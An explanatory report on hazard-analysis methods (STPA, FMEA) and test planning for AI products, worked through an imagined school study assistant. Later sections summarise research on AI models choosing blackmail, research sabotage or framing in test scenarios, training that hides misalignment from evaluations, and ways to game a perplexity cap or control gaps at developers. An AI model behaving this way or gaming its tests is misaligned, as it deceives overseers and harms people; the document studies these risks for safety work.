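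The study assistant is an obvious candidate for that last problem because it gets a new model every month. But only one of the three systems analyzed was a generative model, and none was a chatbot. The lead author carried out the analyses and checked the hazards against published research and with experts. The study is good evidence that people can use STPA on AI systems, but it didn't compare STPA with another method, so it can't show that STPA finds more hazards.

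Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to the scenario in a published safety case sketch and concluded that the method can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found them, and more causes were to be expected because the sketch wasn't meant to be exhaustive. The result supports using some structured method more than it supports STPA in particular. That is still useful, because Mylius found that developers' safety frameworks at the time mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but no systematic way of identifying hazards.

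The most detailed findings about how AI companies govern themselves come from Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They studied an imaginary but typical AI developer whose staff use AI agents to write the company's own software. No developer publishes a full description of its internal controls, so they pieced one together from safety frameworks, system cards, risk reports and laws. They then applied STPA and two related methods:

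- **STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis)** is a way of checking a written plan for a system to see whether every control has someone responsible for it and the feedback it needs.
- **FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method)** is a way of examining how ordinary variations in everyday work can combine into a hazard even if every control works as designed.

Using STECA, they recorded about 50 points where the published plan was incomplete or inconsistent. The documents were fairly detailed about monitoring and code review but much vaguer about who sets the policies behind them. They named nobody to carry out four control actions: maintaining the access policy, assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it each quarter, pausing or restricting a system, and reporting incidents. The gap in risk assessment matters especially because the law requires that assessment. The documents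 also identified someone who could expand a model's use but nobody who could reduce it.

The study assistant's company could have the same imbalance without noticing, because it approves updates every month and may never have withdrawn one.

The STPA part of the study produced scenarios in which staff correctly decide to stop an AI system but do so too late, because the approval procedure is slow or the warning is waiting in a queue. With FRAM, Carlucci and colleagues described how safeguards that are supposed to back one another up could weaken at the same time because of the same pressure to work faster. Under that pressure, staff might reasonably grant exceptions to access rules, drop monitoring rules that never seem to catch anything, and review more and more code with the same number of people.

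Anyone can confirm that the names are missing by reading the documents, although a company may have assigned the job without saying so publicly. The study describes a composite developer, so readers have to check each gap against a particular company. Anthropic, for example, names the officials who approve its Risk Reports, though approving an assessment is a different job from carrying it out. The account of weakening safeguards is more speculative, because FRAM is designed for observing how people really work and the researchers had only descriptions of how they are supposed to work.

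### Effort, diagrams and missing probabilities

STPA can produce a lot of paperwork. The small table of controllers above contains 14 control actions. Considering four types of error for each action gives 56 combinations, and considering four classes of scenario for each of those gives 224, before allowing for different circumstances. It also takes other people's time. For the insulin pump, Rismani's team met two researchers every month for eight months. For the image generators, it held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

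A narrower analysis can take much less time. Thomas and colleagues report that one analysis at Google took 26 hours of engineers' time and found seven critical flaws in a design the company had already approved. Those figures come from training slides by people who promote the method, and the slides include no comparison with an ordinary review of the same length. But they suggest that a small company could spare the time to start with one hazard, such as H1, and follow it through all four steps. Mylius recommends a similar trial with one or two people and a single threat.

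Language models can do some of the drafting. Carlucci and colleagues had one propose loss scenarios and another sort them into types. They caution that this can skew which scenarios people consider and doesn't guarantee full coverage.

A more serious problem is that the results depend on the diagram. Leveson and Thomas argue that mistakes about who controls whom seldom matter much, because an analyst who mislabels a control action as feedback will still consider its absence when looking at missing feedback. This works for a mislabelled arrow but doesn't help if a controller is missing from the diagram. If the study assistant's company leaves out the model's developer, nobody will consider that the developer might retire the old model, and the plan to restore it may turn out to be worthless. The mistake is easy to make because Leveson and Thomas also advise drawing the system's boundary around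 what its designers can control, and the company doesn't control the developer.

Some AI systems are hard to draw as a control structure. Barrett and colleagues limited their framework to one controller and one controlled process. They say it doesn't yet fully address systems with several AI agents, systems that modify their own training, or systems without a single controller.

STPA also gives no probabilities. Its developers defend this, arguing that nobody can know early in a project how likely a hazard is, and that past data are little help if the system is new. They have seen real project teams dismiss as marginal hazards that could plausibly happen. They also mention an aircraft battery whose maker calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

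These are good reasons to distrust early estimates, but a company that can afford only five tests still has to choose among hundreds of scenarios. Because every scenario is linked to a loss, the company can rank those that could injure a pupil ahead of those that could waste a pupil's time. It needs another way to choose between two scenarios that could both injure a pupil. Carlucci and colleagues left their findings unranked because only someone inside a developer would have the data to rank them.

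Lack of access is the main obstacle for outsiders. Rismani's team chose its three systems partly because their developers were willing to cooperate. Without that cooperation, an analyst can read what a company has published about its controls but can't check whether they work. Because some details would help an attacker, Carlucci and colleagues suggest that developers publish summary figures, such as how long it takes to act on an alert, and show the full records to an auditor in confidence.

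A school considering buying the study assistant has less power than an auditor, but it can still ask the company who can withdraw an update, what result would make them do it, and how long it took the last time they tried.

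## How far analysts agree and whether their lists foresee later accidents

FMEA and STPA both produce a long, orderly list, which can look more reliable than it is. Analysts can check the list by having a second team analyse the same system to see whether it finds the same hazards, or by comparing the list with reports of what went wrong. The best evidence from both checks comes from hospitals, which have used FMEA since the early 1990s and collect incident reports from staff.

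### Two teams using the same method

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes two FMEAs that staff from two English teaching hospitals in the same NHS trust carried out in 2009. Both teams analysed the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. They worked separately but described the process in much the same way: a doctor prescribes the drug, a nurse gives it, and staff monitor the patient.

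They disagreed much more about what could go wrong. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, summarises the results. Each team found about 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists, so a failure that one team had listed had about a one-in-three chance of being on the other's list. Together the teams found about 83 different failures, and either team alone would have missed some 40% of them. (The researchers put the overlap at 17%, but that figure counts the shared failures twice in the total.)

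The teams also disagreed on the five most important failures, and their risk priority numbers totalled 1,165 for one team and 4,518 for the other. One team made 26 recommendations and the other 39, with only nine in common. Some of this may reflect real differences between the hospitals, and a single pair of teams can't show how much agreement is typical.

People within a team disagree too. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021) had members of a seven-person team separately score 34 possible failures in lung radiotherapy. For half the failures, members' scores for severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than five points on a ten-point scale.

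STPA also depends on judgement. Carlucci and colleagues applied it to an imaginary AI developer, and they expect that different analysts would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, which make analysts' judgements easier to check but can't eliminate them.

### Two teams using different methods

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared a hospital version of FMEA with SWIFT (Structured What If Technique), a quicker method in which a facilitator goes through a process step by step and asks what would happen if each step went wrong. The researchers tried both methods on a London service for patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The two teams each had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and they worked from the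 same diagram with the same facilitators.

The FMEA team found 72 risks in six hours, including a lunch break, and the SWIFT team found 61 in two hours. The SWIFT team found about six risks per hour of participants' time, compared with fewer than three for the FMEA team. However, the FMEA team also rated how likely each risk was and decided which ones needed more analysis.

Of the FMEA team's 72 risks, 16 had a full match on the SWIFT list, 14 had a partial match and 42 had none. None of the 12 risks the FMEA team considered most serious had a full match, and seven had no match, including recording the wrong dose and failing to make sure the patient understood a new dose.

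If a partial match counts as half, each team found roughly a third of the other's risks. The two antibiotic teams overlapped about as much, even though they used the same method. The comparison is rough because the studies covered different processes and may have matched items differently, but it suggests that who does the analysis may matter as much as which method they use.

Both teams also missed problems the service already knew about. Earlier investigations had identified communication with family doctors and other services as a key weakness, but both lists largely left it out. Potts and colleagues blame the diagram, which showed only the steps the service controlled. The FMEA team discussed whether patients understood their treatment but set the subject aside because it didn't fit the structure. Neither team mentioned needle safety, even though the clinics took blood samples.

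Even if two teams agree, they may both be wrong. For example, if the study assistant's company gives two teams a diagram that shows only its own software, both may overlook what happens after a helper calls a school and nobody answers.

### Comparing the lists with incident reports

Shebl and colleagues also compared the antibiotic FMEAs with the trust's incident reports. Gilmore and Rowbottom made the same kind of comparison for lung radiotherapy. *Validating FMEA output against incident learning data* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2015) covers the planning of a precise, high-dose form of radiotherapy in the same way.

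| Study | Failures on the list | Reported incidents | Incidents of a kind not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shebl and colleagues | About 50 per team | 22 | 9 (41%) |
| Yang and colleagues | 63 | 33 | 13 (39%) |
| Gilmore and Rowbottom | 36 | 38 | 13 (34%) |

FMEA missed 13 of the 33 events that staff had reported, or 39%. Yang and colleagues give the figure as 17% because they divide the 13 missed events by all 76 failures that either the FMEA or the staff reports revealed.

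Many of the missed incidents involved something that happened late or not at all. Seven of the nine missed in the antibiotic study were omitted doses, the most commonly reported type of incident. Nine of the 13 missed in lung radiotherapy were delays or problems with appointment times. Both FMEA and STPA prompt analysts to look for missing actions, so a team that applied those prompts to every step might have foreseen some of these incidents.

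The missed events were mostly mild. In Yang's study, they had significantly lower severity scores than the failures the FMEA had identified. This is only partly reassuring, because the incident reports in these studies describe too little serious harm to show how well FMEA predicts it. Yang's FMEA also identified 43 unreported failures, some of them potentially severe, that a hospital using incident reports alone could not have learned about until they happened.

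These comparisons are also an easier test than real prediction. The antibiotic incidents happened between 2006 and early 2009, and the teams did their FMEAs in 2009. Yang and colleagues also used past reports. Team members could have remembered some of the incidents, so a list written before the events might have missed more.

The incident reports give little support to the teams' frequency estimates. The antibiotic teams expected most failures to happen at least once a month, but staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. The teams may have been too pessimistic, or staff may have reported only a few of the failures that occurred.

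The percentages in the table don't carry over directly to AI. Hospital staff were analysing familiar work, while a company with a new AI product has less experience and may change the model every month, which is a reason to expect its list to miss at least as much. But the company can search its stored conversations for failures that nobody reported, so it could check its list more thoroughly than the hospitals could.

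### FMEA and STPA on the same system

A few researchers have applied both FMEA and STPA to the same system. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) reports one such comparison, for radiosurgery, a treatment that aims narrow beams of radiation at a small target. FMEA produced 132 failure modes, and STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions and 472 scenarios that could cause them.

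One failure mode can have several causes, and analysts using STPA might count each as a separate scenario, so a longer STPA list doesn't necessarily mean that STPA found more hazards. A fair comparison would require matching the two lists item by item, as Potts and colleagues did, and then checking both against incidents.

The comparison comes from Pawlicki, Samost and colleagues (2016), in *Application of systems and control theory-based hazard analysis to radiation oncology*. Co-author Nancy Leveson developed STPA and so had a stake in the result. The paper's library record also lists Varian Medical Systems, which makes radiotherapy equipment, as a sponsor, although it isn't obvious that Varian would benefit if either method did better.

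Users of STPA differ on how complete its results are. Klein (2025), a Google engineer, described its output in a talk as a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss". *STPA for Program Management* (2025), a talk about analysing a programme that curates training in generative AI, calls its results accurate but "not exhaustive". That analysis took two facilitators and the programme's owner about 50 hours in total.

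The results also depend on the analysts' skill. Google found it very difficult to teach people in a two-day workshop to draw a useful control structure, especially to choose the right level of detail. A company trying STPA for the first time shouldn't expect the results that experienced analysts report.

### Google's pilot

Google's engineers have published some of the most favourable reports on STPA. Mylius describes a pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in a Google service. The engineers themselves said that doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

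They made that judgement with hindsight. When analysts already know about an outage, a broad entry such as "the controller receives incorrect feedback" can look like a prediction of it. Finding a defect earlier would have helped only if someone had also recognised its importance and repaired it. The result is a good reason to try STPA, but it doesn't show how many incidents the engineers would have prevented, or whether another method would have found the same defects.

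*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024) uses a 2021 outage to show what STPA can reveal. Google limits how much computing capacity each internal service can use, and an automatic program lowers the limit for services that use less than their share. The program received a usage figure that was far too low for one critical service, so it scheduled a cut. It waited several weeks so that someone could object, but nobody received a notice. The cut took effect and caused a significant outage.

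The program worked as its designers intended, but its input was wrong and the warning it should have produced didn't exist. STPA directs attention to both. Falzone and Sloss report that engineers have since analyzed other Google systems, spending some weeks on each analysis, and have found hundreds of scenarios and repaired problems before they caused outages.

Thomas and colleagues report that STPA has several times identified a critical flaw weeks before it led to a major outage. This is closer to foresight than the hospital studies, because the predictions came before the outages. But Thomas and colleagues promote the method, and they don't say how many of the flaws they identified never caused an outage. It also appears that nobody repaired these flaws in time to prevent the outages.

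### Lists drafted by language models

If a second team adds so many hazards, a language model that can write a second list in minutes is an attractive alternative. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, the 2025 review of attempts to automate FMEA, reports that teams usually identify failures by brainstorming, which is slow and reflects their biases. The review adds that FMEA becomes speculative when a technology has no history of failures. A language model may not help much there, since it learned from descriptions of older systems.

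A company that uses a model to suggest new failure modes also needs to know how many of the suggestions are real and what the model leaves out. To find out, researchers could give a model and a human team the same description of a product, match their lists, and count the real hazards that only the model found, the hazards it missed, and the hazards it invented, such as the failure of a part that the product doesn't have. They could also compare the model's list with incidents, but only those that happened after its training, because it might reproduce earlier ones from its training data.

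A model's draft may also discourage people from thinking of hazards themselves. The lung radiotherapy study gives some indirect evidence, although a person wrote the draft. The facilitator gave the team a list of 34 failures, and the team removed two and added four. The final list missed a third of the reported incidents, though the team may have changed little because the draft was good. The study assistant's company would do better to have its staff write their own lists before they see the model's. It also shouldn't treat two runs of one model as two independent teams, since both are likely to miss the same hazards.

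### What to do about unreliable lists

The practice with the most support is having people work separately before they meet. The antibiotic study shows directly that a second team can add many failures to the first team's list, although nobody has shown that the longer list led to fewer accidents. For the study assistant, two groups of three could each spend an afternoon listing hazards and then combine their lists. Ideally, each group would draw its own diagram of the product, so that an omission in one diagram doesn't affect both lists.

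Ashley and Armitage (2010) also give some support for the joint session. In *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, they found that averaging individual scores can rank failures differently from agreeing on scores as a team. They favour agreement because the discussion shows why people differ. The company should still keep the individual scores, since a single agreed number doesn't show how uncertain the group was.

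The evidence for including people who run the service or are affected by it is less direct. After the antibiotic FMEAs, the researchers asked 56 other staff for comments. Only three replied, but one pointed out missing failures, such as not checking for allergies. In the warfarin study, staff in interviews and a board that included patient representatives had raised problems that both workshops missed. Neither study tested whether adding such people to a team improves its list. Few teams seem to include patients. In the 62 radiotherapy analyses that Hindmarsh and colleagues reviewed, physicists took part in 92%, but the breakdown of participants doesn't mention patients. The study assistant's company should invite a helper who works evenings, a teacher and some pupils, who may know about uses of the product that its engineers have never considered.

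These people also need enough time. In *A group-based hands-on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis* (2026), groups with little time for discussion mainly listed common failures from routine work. In the warfarin study, nine of the ten participants wanted more time. But an FMEA in health care takes 96 hours of staff time on average, according to an estimate Westgard quotes. The lung radiotherapy team needed only 29.5 hours because the facilitator prepared the draft.

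Potts and colleagues recommend recording every issue a team considers out of scope and reviewing these issues regularly to see whether the scope should change. They showed that scope decisions can hide serious risks, but they didn't test whether a written record prevents this. Keeping a record takes very little work, though, and the company can also use it for assumptions such as "a helper is always on duty until ten" or "the memory never stores health information". When one of these stops being true, the company knows which part of the analysis to redo.

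Some evidence supports updating a list as incidents come in. Gilmore and Rowbottom added four failure modes after reading the incident reports. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident-driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a clinic that collected 304 reports in about 15 months. Of these, 133 were relevant to its FMEA, including all six events classed as adverse and 31 of the 32 near misses. The clinic also counted its treatments, so it could calculate that staff reported about six incidents per 10,000 treatment sessions instead of guessing how often failures occurred.

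The evidence for repeating the whole analysis is weaker. Hindmarsh and colleagues mention a Chinese team whose second FMEA produced 20 high-risk failures, none of which had been high-risk in the first. But the team defined high risk as the top-ranked fifth of its list, so dealing with the worst failures would have moved others into that fifth even if nothing had become more dangerous.

None of these studies shows how long to wait before repeating an analysis. The study assistant's company can't realistically repeat the full analysis every month, but it could check its recorded assumptions with each new model and schedule a full repeat perhaps every six months. It should bring the next repeat forward if a serious incident occurs that isn't on the list.

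## Turning hazards into claims and deciding which to test

Suppose two groups at the study assistant's company have combined their lists of hazards, and the combined list is far longer than the company can test. Most of the entries are also too vague to test. For example, "A pupil is in danger and no human helper knows" describes something to prevent, but doesn't specify what evidence would show that the company has failed to prevent it.

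### The four parts of a testable claim

To make a hazard testable, the company has to specify a population, conditions, a measure and a threshold. In one version of this hazard, a pupil's signs of an eating disorder appear gradually over several sessions.

The population is the set of cases the claim covers. Here it is pupils aged 13 to 17 who write in English and show signs of an eating disorder but never say they have one. Without that last condition, the company could fill the test with pupils who state the problem outright, and its alert test already covers them.

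The conditions describe the system and the situation. The company should run the version that pupils use, with its memory on, for four sessions, as in the multi-session test from the STPA. Here the sessions span three weeks, and no single message is alarming enough to trigger the filter.

The measure is what someone counts. The company should again count alerts that reach the helpers' queue, here by the end of the fourth session. It shouldn't count answers that sound concerned, because they don't bring help.

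The threshold is the result that decides whether the company releases the update. This claim needs two thresholds, one for missed pupils and one for needless alerts, because an assistant that sent alerts about every pupil would never miss one in danger. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 pupils show these signs in a given term. If the assistant also sent alerts about 5% of the others, the helpers would get 990 needless alerts on top of the 200 or fewer that matter. At 1%, they would get 198 needless alerts.

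The finished claim might be: "When a pupil aged 13 to 17 shows signs of an eating disorder over four sessions in English without naming it, the current version, with its memory on, alerts a helper by the end of the fourth session at least 90% of the time. It alerts a helper for no more than 1% of pupils who are not in danger."

The thresholds also determine how many scripts the company needs. If it runs 200 scripts and the assistant misses 20, the result is exactly 90%, but the true rate could easily be lower. To be 95% confident that the rate is above 90%, the company can accept at most 12 misses. To be equally confident that the rate of needless alerts is below the 1% limit, it needs to run 299 harmless scripts without a single alert. Both calculations apply only to pupils who write like the ones in the scripts, and adding more scripts of the same kind won't show whether real pupils do.

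A simple pass rate can also hide how bad the failures are. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed relied mainly or only on such rates, and only 36 distinguished levels of severity. The company should count runs in which the assistant merely fails to send an alert separately from runs in which it encourages the pupil to skip meals.

### Claims that no test can settle

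Some harms take too long to appear or happen too rarely to test, and others depend on people the company can't include in a test. The company can still deal with these harms in several ways.

The claim "No pupil can read another pupil's notes" covers every possible attempt, and a test can only sample a few, so the company can argue from the design. An engineer may be able to show that the software never releases notes without the right pupil's login. This argument assumes that the login identifies the right pupil, which may be false when two pupils share a tablet, so the company should test that assumption. Such arguments work much better for the ordinary software around a language model than for the model itself. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of probability.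 They think AI should do the same, but current models are too opaque to support strong guarantees.

The company can monitor a hazard while people use the system. This suits slow harms such as emotional dependence, but the company should decide in advance what monitoring result would make it withdraw a version and who would withdraw it.

The company can restrict how the assistant is used. If no helper works at two in the morning, the company can't support a claim that pupils get help at that hour, but it can switch the assistant off overnight. The drawback is that a pupil who would have written to it then may turn to a general chatbot that has no helpers.

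Finally, the company can record the claim as open. Nobody there knows whether five years of homework help will make pupils worse writers, and a small company is unlikely to find out by itself.

### Calculating what a test is worth

For the claims it can test, the company needs a way to compare the tests. A simple formula gives the value of a test, *V*, on the assumption that the company will release the update unless a test objects:

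*V* = *p* *d* (*L* − *D*) − (1 − *p*) *f* *D* − *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the hazard is present, *d* is the chance that the test detects the hazard when it is present, and *f* is the chance of a false alarm when it is absent. *L* is the loss if the company releases the product with the hazard, *D* is the cost of delaying the release to repair the product, and *c* is the cost of the test.

The first term covers a hazard that the test detects. The company pays for the delay instead of suffering the loss, so it saves *L* − *D*. The second covers a false alarm, when the company pays for an unnecessary delay. If the test misses the hazard or correctly finds nothing, the company releases the update as it would have without a test, so the test adds no value. The formula also assumes that the repair works.

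The table gives three invented examples. The unit is the cost of one test, so *c* = 1, and all three examples use *L* = 100 and *D* = 5.

| What the test looks for | *p* | *d* | *f* | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that the helpers' software can't read | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 6.4 |
| Growing emotional dependence | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 4.3 |
| Self-harm methods given to a pupil who asks outright | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.3 |

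For the unreadable alerts, the calculation is 0.10 × 0.80 × 95 − 0.90 × 0.05 × 5 − 1 = 7.6 − 0.225 − 1, or about 6.4.

The dependence test is poor: it misses 70% of the cases it should find and raises twice as many false alarms as the other two. The self-harm test is excellent, but the model's developer has already trained hard against that failure, so there is rarely anything to find. If the company ranked the tests by how well they measure, the self-harm test would come first and the dependence test last. Ranked by value, the dependence test comes ahead of the self-harm test.

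Ranking by ease of measurement seems to be common. Yu and colleagues found that benchmarks rely mostly on prewritten prompts that make measurement easy. Touzet and colleagues similarly argue that attempts to quantify AI risk depend more on what data are available than on which risks matter most. OpenAI's rule that a tracked risk must be measurable also encourages this kind of ranking.

However, a negative value is a reason not to build a test, but an existing test may still be worth running. If rerunning the self-harm test costs only 0.1, its value rises to about 0.6. The company should keep running the test each month but shouldn't spend its next free fortnight making it slightly more accurate.

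### When the company should delay without a test

The case for testing depends heavily on the assumption that the company releases by default. For emotional dependence, releasing the update untested has an expected loss of 20 (*p* × *L*), and testing first reduces that to 15.7. Delaying the update and repairing the suspected problem without a test has a loss of only 5. The test is therefore worth running only if nobody will hold the release without one. If someone has the authority to hold the release and the engineers know what to repair, delaying and repairing is the better choice.

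For the unreadable alerts, testing first gives the lowest loss, at 3.6, compared with 10 for releasing without a test and 5 for delaying automatically.

A weak test can do harm if the company normally holds an update until it passes a test. A pass on the dependence test lowers the chance that the hazard is present only from 20% to about 16%. If the company treated that pass as sufficient reason to release the update, its average cost would rise from 5 to 15.7. A fail can still be a useful warning, even when relying on a pass would be dangerous.

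### How people can bend the estimates

Multiplying probabilities by losses is valid, unlike multiplying the scores behind a risk priority number. But the probabilities and losses are still guesses, and the people who make them may want a particular answer.

A manager who wants to release on time could put the chance of growing dependence at 5% instead of 20%, which brings the value of the test just below zero. The manager could get the same result by keeping the probability at 20% but counting only lawsuits and lost contracts as losses, which lowers *L* from 100 to 28. Someone who favors the self-harm test need only raise *p* from 1% to 1.4% to justify building it. If there is no limit on *L*, almost any test is worth running. With *L* = 10,000, for example, the self-harm test is worth about 94.

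The company can make this harder. Two people could estimate *p* separately before anyone discusses the release date, and parents and teachers could help set *L*. Publishing the value of *p* at which the decision changes also helps. People may have no idea whether the chance of dependence is 15% or 30% but still agree that it is above 5%, which is enough to justify the test.

### Safety cases and the Nimrod

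A company that has to write a safety case has another reason to prefer claims that are easy to support. The writer starts with a general claim, such as "the assistant is acceptably safe for schools", divides it into narrower claims and looks for evidence for each one. When evidence is missing, the writer can gather it, admit the gap, or change the claim to fit the evidence they have. Changing the claim usually takes the least work. For example, "the assistant alerts a helper when a pupil is in danger" becomes "the assistant alerts a helper when a pupil says outright that they are in danger". Every sentence in the safety case is then true, but it no longer covers pupils who are in danger and don't say so outright.

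A British military accident shows how little a safety case can be worth. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire in mid-air on a routine mission over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

The Nimrod already had a safety case. According to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew it up, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The inquiry's main findings, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, were that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and another 30% "Unclassified". Those involved widely assumed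 that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and the work became a box-ticking exercise. The inquiry concluded that the best opportunity to prevent the accident had been lost.

The analysts had left 70% of the hazards on their list open or unclassified, and the aircraft kept flying, so the failure was not only in listing hazards. Marking a hazard "open" is useful only if someone then has to act on it.

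A long record without accidents can also mislead. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* recounts the inquiry's point that the space shuttle Challenger and the Piper Alpha oil platform could have seemed safe the day before their disasters if judged only by past incidents. It recommends arguing that a company has identified the hazards and controlled the risks, which is easier to check than the claim that a complex system is "safe". Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* describes a proposal for "Risk Cases", which should be succinct, home-grown and easy to understand.

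One accident can't show how often safety cases fail like this, and a written case at least gives a critic something to examine. Touzet and colleagues would keep safety cases but have developers model the risks first and base the case on the results. The study assistant's company could do this on a small scale by finalizing its list of hazards before anyone writes the case. If the writer later narrows a claim, the original wording should stay beside the new wording.

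### Keeping some tests out of training

A test can lose its value if the developer trains the model on it. The model may learn to pass the test without becoming much safer, so *d* falls while *p* stays about the same. If the detection rate of the first test in the table fell from 80% to 10%, its value would fall from 6.4 to −0.3.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested a model in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Misbehaviour on the tests fell from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

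But training on near-copies of the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits that covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

A different training set contained conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. It produced the same improvement on the tests with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better on the audits. Because these conversations bore little resemblance to the tests, the good test score was stronger evidence of how the model would behave in other situations.

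The experiments mostly used two older models from one company, and the audits cover a limited set of failures. Kutasov and colleagues still think it sensible to train directly on a narrow problem, such as one jailbreak. Training directly on a test is dangerous when the test stands for a much broader kind of behaviour.

The study assistant's company doesn't train the model, but its engineers can make the same mistake when they adjust the filter or the model's instructions until the scripts pass. To guard against this, someone else should write a second set of scripts and keep it hidden from the engineers. These scripts should differ in substance as well as wording, for example by describing excessive exercise instead of skipped meals. If the assistant fails any of the hidden scripts, the engineers will need to read some of them to find out why. Those scripts then join the working set, and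 someone has to write replacements.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI ability

Choosing a measure is harder when the hazard is as broad as people losing control of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic discussed one candidate, perplexity, in late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers use it to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

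Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester records the probability *q* that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −ln *q*. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a lower number means better prediction. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, but before reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant.

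OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea on 30 November. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with developers having to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

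Perplexity has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. It can also show when the pace of progress changes. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

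Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives Anthropic's own figures. Kaplan called the measure an excellent research tool but argued that it has drawbacks as a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable, companies could game it, and a cap would encourage them to rely more on reinforcement learning. Lorica illustrates the first drawback with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss (another way of expressing perplexity) but capability scores of 127 and 149.

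Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would, especially once companies had a reason to put all their effort into the other methods.

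In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) show how a company could cheat on a perplexity limit. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would save up better training methods and advance very quickly once the limit was relaxed. They still support the proposal, partly because a concrete number is harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case.

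Pachocki's proposal is not yet a testable claim. It would measure the perplexity of frontier models, but it has no threshold yet, and developers would need a shared set of text because OpenAI's figures come from its own code. The measurement also describes a model before the training that makes it useful. Perplexity measures capability, whereas the hazard is that people can no longer monitor or control what a model does. A sharp fall in perplexity is a good reason to test whether they still can, but staying above a limit is much weaker evidence that they can, so developers shouldn't treat it as proof. The proposal allows for this to some extent, because it would combine perplexity with other measurements.

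### A register of what the company did not test

Whatever the company chooses to test, it will leave out some hazards, and it should keep a register of them. Yu and colleagues found that only 72 of their 210 benchmarks specified the risks they did not cover.

Each entry should give the reason for not testing, what the company is doing instead, who is responsible and what would reopen the question. Part of the study assistant's register might look like this.

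| Hazard | Why there is no test | What the company does instead | Responsible | Reopen when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils become emotionally dependent | Harm takes months, but the model changes monthly | Surveys pupils each term and keeps two schools on one version | Release manager | Survey results worsen |
| Assistant misses signs of danger in Polish | Nobody can write realistic scripts | Limits the assistant to English | Head of product | A bilingual school wants to buy it |
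| A helper calls a school and nobody answers | No school has agreed to a drill | Requires an evening phone number in each contract | Head of support | A call goes unanswered |
| Pupils become worse writers over several years | No way to separate the assistant's effect from other causes | Nothing yet | Chief executive | A relevant study appears, or after a year |

The reasons should be specific, because more money may pay for someone who can write scripts in Polish but won't shorten the wait for a harm that takes years to appear. "Nothing yet" is an acceptable entry if it is true, and schools should be able to read the entry before they buy the product.

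The release manager should sign the register with every update. If an entry passes its review date without action, the chief executive should have to fund a test, restrict the product or explain in writing why the company will continue to accept the risk.

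## Auditing which hazards a set of tests covers

The study assistant's company now has a register of the hazards it knows it doesn't test. It may also be wrong about some of the hazards it believes it tests. A coverage audit checks for this by mapping every test onto a fixed list of hazards and looking at what each test really measures. Outsiders can audit published benchmarks the same way, and researchers have done this for hundreds.

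### How to run the audit

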